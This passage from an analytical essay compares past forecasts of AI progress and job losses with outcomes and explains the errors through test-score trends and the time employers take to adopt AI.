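Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by more. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. A year later, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

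The forecast errors get smaller towards the bottom of the table. The FrontierMath score was about three times the forecast, while the share of work done with AI's help was about 1.4 times the forecast. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on total employment or GDP by now.

### Why forecasters overstated job losses and understated AI progress

A forecast of job losses combines the date AI matures with the time employers take to act on it, and a forecaster can get both wrong in opposite directions. Suppose that in 2023 someone expected AI to master an occupation in 2035 and employers to replace half the staff within two years, by 2037. If AI actually masters the work in 2028, seven years earlier than expected, but employers take 12 years to replace half the staff, they reach that point in 2040, three years later than forecast.

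The two mistakes have different causes. Todd attributes the low forecasts of AI partly to treating test scores as if they rose in a straight line. A rise from 2 to 4 percent is a doubling, so the next step on the same trend may be 8 percent rather than the 6 percent a straight line would predict. Todd also hedged between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since, but the faster one continued.

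Forecasts of job losses tend to be too high because people treat an AI system's test score as a measure of how well it can do a job. Hong and colleagues point out that test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the tests. Real work also requires gathering context and using several tools. Even if an AI system could do all of that, employers would face the same obstacles that have slowed them so far: the cost of checking its work, old data and legal rules.

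A forecast deserves little credit for being right about employment up to 2026, because almost any forecast would have been. If AI had matured in late 2024 in occupations that hold 5 percent of all jobs, and employment in those occupations had then begun halving every ten years, they would have lost 13 percent of their workers after two years. That is less than 0.7 percent of total employment, and the economy added more jobs than that in the year to May 2025.

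Forecasters who now accept that they underestimated AI must decide whether to change only the date of maturity or the half-life as well. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, which implies changing only the date. Narayanan makes an exception for a break with past trends, such as AI that improves itself. People who expect AI to help firms install it would shorten the half-life too. For payroll clerks, moving maturity from 2037 to 2030 brings the loss of half the jobs forward from 2057 to 2050. Also cutting the half-life from twenty years to ten brings it forward to 2040.
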